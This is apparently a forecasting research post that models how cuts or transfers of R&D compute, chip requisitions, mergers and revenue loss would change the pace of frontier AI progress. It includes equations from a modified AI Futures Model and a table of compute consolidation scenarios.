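If this is right, a developer could take many chips from its experiments and still end up with more effective compute. But that would make it hard to explain why OpenAI put only a tenth of its R&D compute spending into final runs. That split would be best in the long run only if $\lambda/\beta$ were 9, in which case doubling the training share would reduce effective compute by about 30 percent.

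The value of experiments probably lies between these extremes. Trial runs and synthetic data count as research spending, but cutting them would make the final run worse. Commercial pressure also kept the final run small. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not scale up GPT-5's training further because that would have delayed the release. A developer could probably double its training share without much harm, but an eightfold increase would be risky.

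### What a tenfold cut would do

A 2026 calculation with a modified version of the AI Futures Model covers a much harsher case, in which a developer loses 90 percent of its R&D compute. It assumes the developer cuts experiments, automated researchers and training by the same proportion. In the median simulation, progress is about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.

The modification concerns how new algorithms affect old training. The standard version multiplies all the training compute accumulated so far by today's software efficiency, which creates a problem when compute suddenly falls. If the modeller cuts the accumulated total tenfold, the developer's best AI model instantly becomes much worse in the calculation, even though the developer still has it. If the modeller leaves the total alone, every new algorithm improves training done years ago, and the fall in compute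 slows progress by no more than about half.

The modified version instead applies new algorithms only to operations performed from then on. With $T$ for training operations per year, $S$ for software efficiency and $K$ for accumulated effective compute,

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = T \times S, \qquad \text{so the rate of progress is} \quad \frac{T \times S}{K}$$

A tenfold cut in $T$ immediately makes progress ten times slower. Software continues to improve, so each new operation is worth more relative to the accumulated total, and progress partly recovers. It settles at the rate at which software improves, which is itself lower because researchers have fewer chips. The eventual slowdown is

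$$N = \left( r \times 10^{\phi} \right)^{1/(1+\phi)}$$

where $r$ is the factor by which research effort falls and $\phi$ describes how quickly software improvements become harder to find. If they never become harder, the slowdown is simply $r$. If they become harder very quickly, it approaches the full factor of ten. As an illustration, a fourfold fall in research effort and a $\phi$ of 0.8 give a slowdown of six.

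The result depends mainly on how fast software is improving now, which is uncertain, and on a poll of AI researchers about the value of experiment compute. The estimate is about five instead of six if the cut comes two years before AI can automate programming. The model also treats all training as one continuous run, so a developer that had to train a new model from scratch would lose more time than the estimate implies.

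The calculation compares a developer whose compute falls tenfold and then stays constant with one whose compute stays at its original level. A chip supply shock alone would not cause a tenfold fall for anyone. After a halt in chip supply, the world's total compute would stay at its original level. A developer's compute might fall tenfold if the government requisitioned its chips for a rival, and that rival would then have more compute than either developer in the comparison.

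### Who bears the loss?

A developer that gathers chips for a 90-day training run can use them for experiments during the other nine months of the year. If the chips come from a rival, or from a company that used them to recommend videos, the leading developer can do more research and someone else bears the loss. This weakens the objection to a largest-run shock, as long as the leading developer does not have to take the chips from its own research.

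The estimate that a tenfold cut in R&D compute would slow progress sixfold can also be used to estimate the gain from extra compute. If progress varies with a power of R&D compute, the exponent is 0.78, and a developer that doubled its R&D compute would progress about 1.7 times as fast as one whose compute stayed the same. This is a rough extrapolation, because the original calculation covered only cuts and the returns to extra chips could be lower.

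A merger would replace more of the lost research than a transfer of chips alone. Suppose that two developers have equal staff and compute, and that a government gives one of them all the other's chips. Greenblatt's equation implies that the recipient's software research would speed up by 37 percent. The other developer's researchers would have almost nothing to run their experiments on, so much of their work would be lost. If they moved along with the chips, the recipient's staff and compute would both double, and so would its rate of progress.

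#### When the leader learns from its rivals

Whitfill and colleagues' model counts only a developer's own experiments, but ideas also spread through publications, rumours and staff who change jobs. If every useful idea reached every developer quickly, algorithmic progress would depend on the whole industry's experiments. Taking a rival's research chips would then enlarge the leader's training run but add little to the total amount of research. The total could even fall if the two laboratories would have explored different approaches and the leader explored only its favourite. Chips taken from advertising or video recommendations would still add to the total.

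The available evidence is about companies that learn from the leaders. Denain and Wu expected these followers to need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its training share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and it is unclear how much leaders learn from followers. The leader would probably lose most if an equally advanced rival disappeared, especially one that published its methods.

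With fewer rivals, the leader would also face less pressure to release models quickly. This could slow the leader down, but it could also allow longer training runs, since competition is probably why OpenAI kept GPT-5's training short. In wartime, the government's demands might replace commercial pressure.

#### What happens to revenue

Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). It spent almost $10 billion on compute that quarter, so its revenue was roughly $17 billion. If less than a third of its chips served customers and the rest did research, closing its products would increase its R&D compute by at most half. By Greenblatt's equation, that would speed up software research by about 20 percent, but the company would lose nearly all its income.

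Anthropic could survive this for a while. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. That would pay for a little over three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, ignoring salaries and other costs. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) also concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

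That conclusion applies to normal financial markets, which a war over Taiwan would disrupt. But Anthropic's commitments of roughly $800 billion must be largely for compute it has not yet received. If suppliers couldn't deliver the hardware, Anthropic would presumably pay much of that bill later. Lost revenue would therefore hurt mainly after the first year or two, though it would hurt a developer with less cash immediately.

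The leader may not lose any revenue. If a halt makes AI services scarce, a developer that keeps serving customers can charge them more, and customers of a rival that has shut down will need another provider. The leader loses revenue only if it moves chips from serving customers to research, or if a recession leaves customers unable to pay.

### The leading developer's R&D compute

The leading developer's R&D compute best captures these effects. It excludes chips used to recommend videos or owned by other companies, and it shows whether consolidation has brought in new chips or only moved them between research projects.

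R&D compute can grow by a much smaller factor than the largest run because it starts from a larger base. The table uses OpenAI at the end of 2025, when it had about 900,000 H100e for research. In the first row, OpenAI keeps all of these, moves a quarter of its customer-serving chips to research and rents two sites the size of Colossus 1. The two training-run columns use 160,000 H100e for a run the size of Grok 4's, and the first row uses the earlier guess of 1.3 million H100e for a single run.

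| Chips gathered | Growth in R&D compute | Equivalent at fourfold annual growth | Growth in the largest run | Equivalent at 4.5-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agreement | 1.9× | 6 months | 8× | 1.4 years |
| All compute of the five best-resourced developers | 6.8× | 1.4 years | 38× | 2.4 years |
| Half the world's operating stock | 8.9× | 1.6 years | 50× | 2.6 years |

One company acting by agreement could keep its training run on trend for more than a year, but its total R&D compute for only about six months, or seven if R&D compute had been growing threefold a year instead of fourfold. The training run can stay on trend longer because the company can move chips to it from experiments, whereas it can increase total R&D compute only by taking chips from customers or other owners.

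For a halt of a few months, it matters little which quantity the modeller shocks, because chips already on their way to data centres keep arriving and algorithmic progress slows gradually. If the halt lasts a year or more and the timeline model includes algorithmic progress, R&D compute is the better quantity to shock. The modeller would let R&D compute level off, add any chips the developer gathered, and divide the total between training and experiments. If leading developers already used most of the world's chips, R&D compute would closely follow the world stock. A model that contains only the size of the largest run has no input for R&D compute, so the modeller would have to add the lost research as a separate delay.
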